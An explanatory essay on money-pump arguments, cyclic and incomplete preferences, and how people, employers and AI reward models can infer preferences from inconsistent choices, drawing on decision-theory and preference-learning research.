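The person would accept the last offer, because they value the hour as much as the day and would also get $1. Refusing the $25 would therefore leave them with an hour and $1, which they value at $21 in choices about work, so they would take the $25. This means they would end up with $25 if they refused the opening offer. They value the day at $30, so they would rather pay $1 to keep it, and the trader could have charged almost $5.

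Gustafsson also considers a pump that repeats offers the person has refused. To predict how that pump will unfold, the person has to trust themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. The pump above avoids this assumption because the person's rational choice ends the series immediately.

The argument also needs the premise that only options still within reach should affect a choice. Another premise is that preferences are irrational if they would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, even one that never arises. Gustafsson therefore doesn't claim that money pumps are common or that consistent preferences are useful. The gym, the employer and the insurer matter more than a hypothetical trader to someone deciding whether to spend an afternoon making their exchange rates consistent.

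Some critics object that the argument proves too much. In their example, a person receives an endless series of offers, each adding to their winnings, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. A person who simply prefers more money seems bound to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require them to accept every offer. If it did, they would foresee the fee and refuse the first one.

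### Which differences between domains count?

The person could also escape the pump by describing the options in more detail. They might prefer the day minus $1 over $25, but prefer $25 over "the day minus $1, when I could have kept the day for free". Gustafsson replies that if there were no limit on such descriptions, any set of choices would count as consistent. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

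In one of his examples, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If a person can reasonably care about cowardice, staying at home is a different option in each case, and there is no cycle.

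The three exchange rates likewise conflict only if a healthy day is the same good in every domain. So we have to judge which differences between domains matter before we can use a money pump to show that anything is wrong.

### Sticking to a plan

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on LessWrong, objects that an agent could consider the whole series of offers instead of treating each choice as its last. A person facing the three offers could plan to refuse them all, remember the plan and keep the day for free. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

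Gustafsson argues that keeping to a plan doesn't rescue cyclic preferences. At the last offer, the person prefers the hour and $1 to the day, so keeping to the plan means acting against their own preference. If making the plan changed that preference, they have given up the preferences they were supposed to be defending. They might instead want to honour the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks a past decision alone gives no reason to do so.

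A defender of resolute choice can reply that avoiding a foreseeable loss is a good enough reason. But under the plan, a person's starting point arbitrarily determines which domain's preference they must override. Someone who starts with a healthy day has to override their preference in the exercise domain. If they had started with $25 and faced similar offers, they would have had to override their preference in the insurance domain.

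### Options that a person can't rank

Preferences from different domains may also leave gaps instead of forming cycles. Elliott Thornley gives the example of a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they still have no preference. Gustafsson doesn't count it as a gap if the person just hasn't compared the two. A person can have complete preferences if they would rank any two options when asked, just as a calculator can add numbers it has never added.

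A person with a real gap might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus $1. But nothing in their preferences forces them to do so. To construct a pump that does force them, Gustafsson adds a rule of caution: don't risk an outcome worse than one you could secure unless you might also get something better. The owner of the egg then faces four offers, and again accepting any of them ends the series:

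1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The person might accept or refuse the last offer, so refusing the earlier free swap for the album could leave them with the album minus $1, with no chance of anything they prefer to the album. A cautious person would therefore take the album. Because they have no preference between the album and the egg minus $2, they might accept the second offer if they reached it. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2, with no chance of anything they prefer to the egg minus $1. So they accept the first offer and pay $1, although they could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

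In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes blocking such pumps with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. A person who follows this policy can safely refuse the first offer, because they won't later pay $1 for a swap they refused for free, or $2 for an egg they refused to buy for $1.

This policy has little downside for a person with gaps. It never makes them act against a preference if they know the offers in advance, can reason backwards and have transitive strict preferences. But the person with the three exchange rates would have to act against a preference. After turning down $25, they would have to refuse the hour and $1, even though they prefer that to the day they are holding.

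Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following a plan whenever one doesn't prefer to deviate from it. He asks what would be irrational about deviating if the person has no preference either way. This question is a problem for anyone who claims that rationality requires the policy. Thornley needs only the weaker claim that a capable agent with incomplete preferences could adopt the policy and would have good reason to. Thornley has the better case on that question, so gaps between domains don't by themselves expose an agent to certain loss.

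### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an advanced artificial agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley's main argument is that the theorems usually cited don't show this.

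The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms about preferences to expected utility, but neither involves dominated strategies. Dutch-book arguments do involve sure losses, but they apply to inconsistent degrees of belief. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

One critic of the post called its title "just straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems clearly do concern coherence. Others preferred a looser definition, under which any theorem that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency is a coherence theorem. Thornley does not object to calling the theorems relevant, but an argument that every capable agent will maximize expected utility requires the stronger claim.

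Another critic tried to prove the missing theorem by describing a trader who exploits gaps in an agent's preferences to complete a cycle of trades. The argument relies on the agent accepting swaps in either direction between two goods when it has no preference between them. But an agent that would rather not lose money can refuse a swap, and Thornley's policy gives it a way to do so.

Another reply is that an agent following the policy may come to look as if it had complete preferences, because each choice restricts later ones. Its apparent ranking would then depend on the order in which it met the options, much as the first price people named in Ariely and colleagues' experiments shaped the prices they named later. An observer could fit a utility function to the agent's later behaviour without discovering any ranking it had at the start.

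Thornley is right that the cited theorems do not by themselves show that inconsistency leads to loss. Money-pump arguments do show this, but only with assumptions about how agents treat plans and past choices.

### What people learn from losing money

When a student's prices and choices formed a cycle, Sarah Lichtenstein walked him through an imaginary money pump. He saw the problem at once and considered lowering his price for the long shot, but only to make himself "look rational". He thought 399 points, just below his price for the safer bet, would be too low for the long shot, and that he still wouldn't be happier playing it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript therefore shows that he understood the argument but didn't discover which of his answers was wrong.

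Real losses have a clearer effect. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made participants carry out losing cycles of trades whenever their choices between bets contradicted the prices they had put on them. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they continued to do so with new pairs of bets.

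The effect also carried over to another kind of good. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (*Rationality Spillovers*, 2001) found fewer reversals even in hypothetical choices between chances at environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, where participants had no money to lose. The main change was that people put lower values on the long shots. In a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples.

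After losing money, people priced long shots lower, which fits the earlier finding that most reversals come from overpricing them. But a person can avoid a money pump by changing any answer in the cycle, so the experiments don't show that the new prices are right. People also put lower values on unlikely prizes in tasks unrelated to reversals, which could be either a correction or excessive caution.

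Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn the same lesson in everyday markets. They argue that outside the laboratory, people meet obvious money pumps mainly in confidence tricks and protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. They therefore tested whether ordinary trading would remove reversals. In groups of five or seven, 175 students bought and sold two bets in auctions: an 81 percent chance of £4 and a 19 percent chance of £18. The students repeated each auction six times, then chose between the bets.

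| Reversal | Selling, round 1 | Selling, round 6 | Buying, round 1 | Buying, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, valued the long shot more | 49 | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot, valued the safer bet more | 10 | 19 | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. In the selling auctions, reversals were split more evenly between the usual kind and its opposite, but the usual kind remained much more common.

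The design also casts doubt on Cox and Grether's finding that repeated markets reduce reversals. Their auctions set the market price at the second-lowest asking price. Students who adjusted their prices towards the market price would therefore lower them, especially for long shots, whose value is harder to judge. Reversals could then decline without anyone becoming more rational. Loomes and colleagues used the median price to avoid this bias. Their results suggest that people learn consistency when inconsistency visibly costs them money, but not simply from taking part in a market.

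### Revising a choice or dropping the rule

Asking people whether they value consistency is a more direct way to find out. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck gave participants an incentive to select honestly the axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke an axiom that someone had selected, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the person reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

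For these people, at least some violations were mistakes by their own standards. That is a better reason to be consistent than the risk of being exploited by a trader they will probably never meet. But the evidence concerns rules for lotteries, and a person can accept transitivity without knowing which of their exchange rates to revise.

A practical argument for consistency that doesn't involve trades or losses is that preferences should help people choose. If someone with cyclic preferences has to pick one of $25, a healthy day, and an hour with a $1 bonus, their preferences don't determine a choice, because for each option there is another they prefer. They can still choose, but must do so on some other basis.

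### Sugden's case for respecting inconsistent choices

The economist Robert Sugden, one of Loomes's co-authors, thinks people's choices can still deserve respect when their preferences are incoherent. He argues in a 2004 article on his "opportunity criterion", and later in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), that it is good for people to have more opportunities to get whatever they may want, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent. A responsible person, in his sense, treats their past, present and future choices as their own and doesn't ask anyone to correct them.

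On this view, someone who pays $29 for health cover after skipping a workout has used opportunities they wanted at the time. Losing $7 may be a reason for them to reconsider, but it doesn't justify anyone else removing the options. Sugden also proved, without assuming that consumers' preferences are coherent, that competitive markets can satisfy his criterion.

But someone must still decide when a person's choices conflict and the person isn't there to choose. Suppose an employer has to set the default in a wellness scheme to either $25 or a healthy day, and an employee would take the money if the form came from the payroll office but the healthy day if it came from the insurer. Sugden can recommend offering both and letting the employee switch. He addresses his advice to people looking for agreements that benefit them all, not to a planner who chooses on their behalf. The employer still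 has to pick a sender, though, and can't do so by deferring to the employee's choice, because that choice depends on the sender. To resolve such conflicts, some economists have proposed welfare criteria that give some of a person's choices more authority than others.

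## Can a learner recover the preferences behind inconsistent choices?

The employee takes the $25 on payroll's form but the healthy day on the insurer's. To set the default in the wellness scheme, the employer could try to work out which the employee really prefers and treat the other choice as a mistake. The employer would then be a learner, meaning any person or machine that infers preferences from choices in order to act on them. This is difficult because the employer sees only the choices, not what the employee wants or the decision rule that turns those wants into choices.

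### Too many explanations

Each row of this table fits the employee's behaviour perfectly:

| What the employee wants | How the employee chooses |
|---|---|
| The money more than the day | Well on payroll's form, but the insurer's form misleads them |
| The day more than the money | Well on the insurer's form, but payroll's form misleads them |
| Nothing in particular | Follows the form, whatever they want |
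| To take money from payroll and days from the insurer | Always picks what they want most |
| To do the opposite of that | Always picks what they want least |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that any preferences fit any behaviour under a suitable decision rule, because one possible rule produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for a learner who can already predict what the person would do in every situation. The learner therefore can't rule out a serious error. Whatever the learner does, some preferences that fit the evidence would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

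Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three rows of the table add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest explanations available. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid. If we reverse all of a person's preferences and also reverse how the decision rule responds to them, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long.

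Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of anchoring, for example, would have to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts each person's price for each product. All these results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation, but they would have to know that explanation already.

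The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. In the table, assuming that the sender is only a frame rules out the last two rows, and assuming that wants influence choices rules out the third. To decide between the first two, the employer has to judge which form misleads. That judgement is easy if the insurer's form mentions the $25 only in small print.

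Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and infer from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and infer from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If we could see that she calls only when she expects to win, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know which process in her brain represents her chance of winning.

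### Assuming a particular bias

A learner can make progress by assuming that people have specific biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and who discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a benefit d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Someone with k = 1 takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

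Some people in the model are naive and don't foresee this change of mind, while others are sophisticated and plan around it. Suppose both kinds prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop on the way there. A naive person sets off for the café but gives in at the doughnut shop. A sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. The program starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs and levels of impatience, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each observed route.

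In one test, a person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency reached the opposite conclusion and had to treat the detour as a random error. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to provide much support for the program's answer. The person was also fictional, so the experiment compares the program with human judgement, not with anyone's actual preferences.

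The experiments also show how much the answer depends on which biases the learner considers. When people knew that the traveller was well informed and had gone to the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for a stop at the doughnut shop. Without that information, they more often suggested that the traveller hadn't known about a nearer doughnut shop or preferred the farther one.

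A wrong assumption about bias can do more harm than ignoring bias. Suppose someone regards a doughnut now and the benefit of a walk tomorrow as an even trade. If they discount hyperbolically with k = 1, the walk is really worth two doughnuts. If they don't discount at all, it is worth one, and an adviser who assumes k = 1 will tell them to give up one and a half doughnuts for it. Choices over longer delays can show whether the person discounts hyperbolically, but not that the discounting is a mistake, because one could hold that people only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is close.

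### Inattention and learning

Two papers from 2026 study other ways in which a learner can misread people. The first concerns the training of AI chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score. It assumes that the difference between two scores equals the log odds of choosing one answer over the other, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, instead assumes that

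log odds = η + β × (true difference in value),

where β measures how much attention people pay to the difference, and η is any tendency to favour one answer for reasons such as its position.

If 55 percent of people choose answer A over answer C, the log odds of choosing A are about 0.2. If no systematic bias affects the choices, the log odds equal the true difference in utility multiplied by β, which measures how sensitive choices are to that difference. The true difference could then be 0.2 with β = 1, or 2 with β = 0.1. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the two answers are similar in quality or differ in a way that people find hard to notice.

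If attention varies between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 52 percent of the time, A over C 55 percent, and B over C 75 percent, perhaps because A is written so differently that comparing it with the others takes more effort. When each pair gets the same number of votes, the model ranks answers by their average share of wins. B averages 61.5 percent and A averages 53.5 percent, so B comes first. More votes of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Xing shows that even for a single pair, halving attention roughly quadruples the votes needed to tell which answer is better.

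Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models, and found more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention could be the cause, but so could disagreement between voters, since the votes come from many people. In a separate set of visual comparisons, response times gave information about the size of a difference that was missing from single choices, which supports using response times to separate weak preferences from noise.

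The other paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. How much an observer can infer depends on how these people's choices improve. Suppose we know only that their average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best genre, shrinks towards zero. Then guessing that their latest choice is their favourite works almost as well as their own choices do. But no method can reliably recover how much they like the other genres, because someone who settles on thrillers may like comedies nearly as much or hate them.

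The observer can learn more if people keep making errors of a known kind. Suppose their estimates of each genre's value become accurate, but they still choose a genre with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is its estimated value and β is known. If they then watch twice as many thrillers as comedies, the difference in value is (ln 2)/β, or about 0.69 when β = 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the relative values of all the options from these frequencies. The errors are informative only because the observer knows how they depend on value, which is the kind of assumption the observer can't get from behaviour alone.

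### Choices that never conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule meant to avoid assumptions about hidden preferences. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, however the choice is framed and whatever other options there are. Suppose someone asks for 40 cents to hear an unpleasant sound after a low anchor and 60 cents after a high one, and no other framing moves the amount outside that range. Accepting is then better than refusing for offers above 60 cents and worse for offers below 40 cents. The rule doesn't rank the two for offers in between.

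The analyst still has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. Having just heard a high number is part of the act of choosing, so it belongs to the frame. They also let the analyst exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion, but want an explicit justification.

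The rule can't produce cycles if we know what the person would choose from every finite menu. If it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a, the person could never choose any of the three when all were available, yet they have to choose something. For example, the person with the three exchange rates prefers $25 to an hour with a $1 bonus, the hour with the bonus to a healthy day, and the day to $25. Suppose they take the $25 when offered all three. The rule then doesn't rank the day above the $25, because they chose the $25 when the day was available. The other two rankings remain, so no option ranks above the $25. If they had taken the day instead, no option would have ranked above the day. A single choice from the three options therefore determines which one the rule puts on top, even though a decoy or a change of wording might have altered that choice.

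The rule often leaves options unranked, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule must either rank fewer pairs or sometimes rank an option the person rejected above the one they chose.

### People whom the frame doesn't sway

Suppose the wellness scheme has 100 employees, and we know what each would choose on both forms:

| Choice on payroll's form | Choice on the insurer's form | Employees |
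|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | 45 |
| Day | Day | 15 |
| Money | Day | 40 |
| Day | Money | 0 |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the money higher for 45 employees and the day higher for 15. It does not rank the two for the other 40, the only employees for whom the choice of form matters.

In practice, each employee usually fills in only one form, so the employer can't tell who is consistent. If the employer assigns the forms at random, about 85 percent of those with payroll's form will take the money, compared with 45 percent of those with the insurer's. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about the consistent employees from these two figures. Their method makes four assumptions:

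- The form doesn't change what people prefer.
- The people who get one form are like those who get the other.
- Anyone who would choose the same option on both forms prefers that option.
- The forms sway people in one direction only, here towards the money on payroll's form and the day on the insurer's.

Under these assumptions, only consistent employees take the money on the insurer's form (45 percent) or the day on payroll's form (15 percent). So 60 percent of employees are consistent, and 75 percent of those (45/60) prefer the money. Between 45 and 85 percent of all employees prefer it, depending on what the swayed employees want.

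If some employees react against the forms, the method understates the size of the majority among consistent employees. Suppose 35 employees always take the money, 5 always take the day, 50 follow the forms, and 10 do the opposite. The employer would see the same 85 and 45 percent, but 35 of the 40 consistent employees, or 87.5 percent, would prefer the money.

The consistent employees can represent the rest only if being swayed by the form is unrelated to what people prefer. That could be true if people follow the form when they happen to be tired, but not if they resist it only when they care a lot and those who want the money care more. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with the same observed characteristics, such as age and pay, so that the consistent members of each group only have to represent the swayed members of that group.

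Another approach is to make people harder to sway without changing what they want. Suppose a clearer version of both forms raises the share who take the money on the insurer's form from 45 to 50 percent, and the share who take the day on payroll's form from 15 to 30 percent. Another 20 percent of employees now choose consistently, and only a quarter of them prefer the money, compared with three quarters of those who were consistent from the start. The originally consistent employees were therefore a poor guide to this group's preferences, and may be a poor guide to those of the 20 percent who are still swayed.

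Goldin and Reck applied their method to a company that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment was 49.1 percent under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out, which implies that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent and that 77.7 percent of these preferred to enrol. But in groups with more consistent employees, a larger share preferred enrolment, so the consistent employees probably weren't typical. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 70.9 percent of the employees swayed by the default preferred to enrol. The estimate falls to 56.1 percent in a model where people resist the default only if enough is at stake. Both estimates imply that most employees overall preferred to enrol (75.0 and 69.2 percent), but the estimate for the swayed employees depends heavily on the model.

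The method also can't detect a bias that operates under both systems. If impatience stops someone from enrolling whatever the default, the method counts that person as preferring not to enrol.

### Is there a preference to recover?

These estimates assume that each swayed employee has a preference that the frame hides. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. They argue that these economists picture a rational agent with consistent preferences trapped inside a psychological shell, but don't explain how that agent would form its preferences.

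In one experiment, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the high price or the low one is the mistake.

To test whether better reasoning would help, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same tastes as Joe but has unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but that may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can follow the display, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning. If rationality required him to have a fixed preference, he might have to invent one, and the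 cafeteria couldn't learn from it what Joe wants.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product, we can assume that customers want to pay less, so someone who misreads a complicated tariff and pays more has made an error. Tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no objective ranking of cake and fruit.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a form of purification. To him, a preference is a judgement that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, so the position of a cake shouldn't affect it. But he accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, which is all that the SuperReasoner argument needs. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) argues that purification can do without an inner agent if we base it on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's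 attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't identify a unique preference, because the employee could become consistent by always taking the money or by always taking the day.

The criticism affects the two methods differently. Infante and colleagues consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach similar to purification, and call its basic rule "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so much unranked. But that rule only summarizes choices, so it doesn't assume a hidden preference. The criticism is stronger when an analyst excludes some choices as impaired and takes the rest to show what the person truly wants. For Goldin and Reck's method, the 75 percent figure for consistent employees still holds, but any estimate for the swayed employees depends on their having preferences at all. If those 40 people have no settled preference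 between $25 and a healthy day, data on their choices can't reveal one, but the employer still has to set their default.

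## How can a learner act without a single utility function?

Programs that act on people's behalf face the same problem as the employer setting a default. Suppose an assistant program manages money and time for the person in the work–exercise–insurance example and can buy health cover that costs $28 for each healthy day gained. The person's insurance choices imply that a healthy day is worth $30 to them, but their choices about work and exercise together imply $20. The assistant could fit one function and accept the errors, keep a separate function for each context, act only where the evidence agrees, choose by lottery, or ask the person.

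### One function with errors

If the three exchange rates are fitted by least squares, a healthy day is worth $26.21 and an hour is worth $22.89. The assistant would decline cover that the person would buy at $28, and turn down overtime that they would accept at $21 an hour. This policy treats the conflict as error around a single set of values. It can decide every choice and can't lose money in a cycle of trades, but its values may match none of the person's choices.

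AI developers do something similar when they fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices between chatbot answers. The fitted scores form a reward model, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Written as a formula, the probability of choosing answer y over answer z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where r is the score. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a random utility model whose random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

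The formula can't reproduce a cycle. The adviser described earlier chooses meeting place a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time. To match each majority, the preferred place's score must lead by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three leads would then add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If the learner sees each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three places the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

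When some pairs appear more often in the data than others, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs appear most. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training finds the closest available probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If a and b appear together ten times as often as each other pair, the scores are about 0.29 for a, 0 for c and −0.29 for b. This ranking agrees with the majority for a over b but contradicts the majorities for b over c and c over a.

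Duplicates can also change the ranking. If we add a copy of b and compare every pair equally often, a comes first because it beats both copies, and c comes last because it loses to both. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that near-duplicates are common among chatbot answers because one answer can be worded in many ways. Training can then magnify small errors in the scores. Under the usual objective, a score lead of 0.1 can multiply an answer's probability relative to its rival's by more than seven if training pushes hard enough towards high scores.

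Even when preferences contain no cycle, a score can fail to represent them if its formula is too simple. For example, a score that is linear in working hours can't rank a 30-hour job above both a 20-hour and a 40-hour job that are otherwise identical, even if everyone prefers the 30-hour job. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, developed a method for fitting linear scores that penalizes them for contradicting unanimous and majority preferences. On one set of real judgements, it produced 16 percent fewer contradictions than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

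The loss from using one score can be small in practice. In Xing's analysis of 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, the cyclic part was 4.2 percent of the total, compared with 2.5 percent expected from noise. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and some of that loss was noise. When ties were counted as half a win for each side, the excess over noise was not statistically significant.

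Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, tested a reward model that adds a cyclic term to the difference in scores. On RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers, accuracy rose from 55.9 to 57.6 percent with a small language model and from 70.1 to 71.0 percent with a larger one. Changing design details moved accuracy by up to 1.1 points, and the cyclic term may also have captured some ordinary ranking information. The gains are therefore weak evidence that cycles matter in these data.

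### Cycles among people and within one person

Most machine-learning research on cyclic preferences is about votes from many people. If three people each held a different one of the adviser's three daily rankings, their votes would produce the same two-thirds majorities.

A learner that sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart, although they call for different responses. The adviser's cycle disappears once the learner knows what day it is. The three people still disagree after the learner knows all their rankings, so it has to decide how to treat them fairly. Some people also seem to have cycles that no missing information explains, as with Tversky's gambles.

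Developers sometimes deal with preference cycles by cleaning the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) traces these cycles to near ties, subjective questions and conflicting groups of annotators, and describes a process for finding the cycles before training. Removing careless answers makes sense, but if the developer also removes disagreements between groups, a single score will fit better only because the data no longer show what some people want.

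### A separate function for each context

An assistant with a separate utility function for each domain would buy the cover at $28, because it values a healthy day at $30 in insurance decisions. It would reproduce the person's choices in every domain, including the three trades that together cost them $7. This policy assumes that the assistant can recognize which domain a choice belongs to and that the person really wants different things in different domains.

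A learner that doesn't record the context will average choices made in different contexts. Suppose an employee always takes $25 on payroll's form and always takes a healthy day on the insurer's. If 70 percent of the recorded choices come from payroll's form, a model that ignores the form will predict a 70 percent chance that the employee takes the money, which is wrong for both forms. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, avoids this by learning several sets of weights and using the observed circumstances to determine how much each set counts.

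Learning hidden contexts from separate comparisons may be impossible. Suppose half of a group ranks three options a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. The group splits evenly on every pair. It also splits evenly on every pair if half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, although b is now the favourite of half the group instead of everyone's second choice.

A learner can tell these cases apart by asking each person two questions, because nobody in the first group prefers b to both a and c, while half of the second group does. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences vary across a population. To look for hidden contexts within one person, a learner could likewise ask related questions on the same occasion.

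*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the idea of hidden contexts to a single agent, explaining a language model's cyclic choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings. A user who gets an answer based on one of these rankings may then see something quite unlike the model's average behaviour.

Separate functions also leave less data for each context. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, reduce this problem by keeping a person's underlying preferences fixed and letting the context change how much each feature matters. A robot that has learned to put safety before speed then doesn't have to relearn this when a stove becomes hot. In a study with 12 people, participants successfully taught the system their own preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead adapts a reward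 model to a new context using a few example comparisons, and tracks how uncertain each prediction is.

None of this settles a choice that spans contexts. When an employer offers either $25 or a healthy day as a benefit, the assistant will choose the money if it combines the work and exercise rates, but the healthy day if it uses the insurance rate. The choice then depends on the rule for recognizing contexts. A utility function could take the whole menu into account, but *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that such a function can rank the options consistently within each menu and still reverse the order of two options when others change.

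### Acting only where the evidence agrees

Each of the three utility functions that fit two of the person's domains values a healthy day at either $20 or $30. The assistant could treat one option as better than another only if all three functions agree. It would buy cover that costs less than $20 per healthy day and decline cover that costs more than $30. If the cost fell between those amounts, it would ask the person or follow a safe default. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this policy leaves conflicting cases unranked.

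The policy assumes that any value the person would accept on reflection lies between $20 and $30, which may be false if the same bias affects several domains. It also needs a sensible default within that range. At $28, buying the cover could cost the person up to $8 per healthy day, while declining it could cost them at most $2, so declining is safer. But a default for each separate choice isn't enough. An assistant that acts arbitrarily within the range could sell a healthy day for $21 and later buy one for $29. To avoid this, it has to remember what it has already turned down, as in Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences.

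A learner can also let people say that they can't compare two options. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study a program that shows someone two courses of action, such as two ways of driving. The person can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. The program learns a separate value for each objective, such as speed and safety. It expects more "incomparable" answers when the objectives favor different options, so these answers show where the objectives conflict.

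This kind of model is harder to fit. "Incomparable" should be a likely answer when the first option is much faster but less safe than the second, and also when it is much slower but safer. Halfway between these cases, where the options are equally fast and equally safe, "equally good" should be the most likely answer. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with this pattern has a convex loss function. A convex function is bowl-shaped, which guarantees that a search won't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The learner also needs to know the number of objectives in advance.

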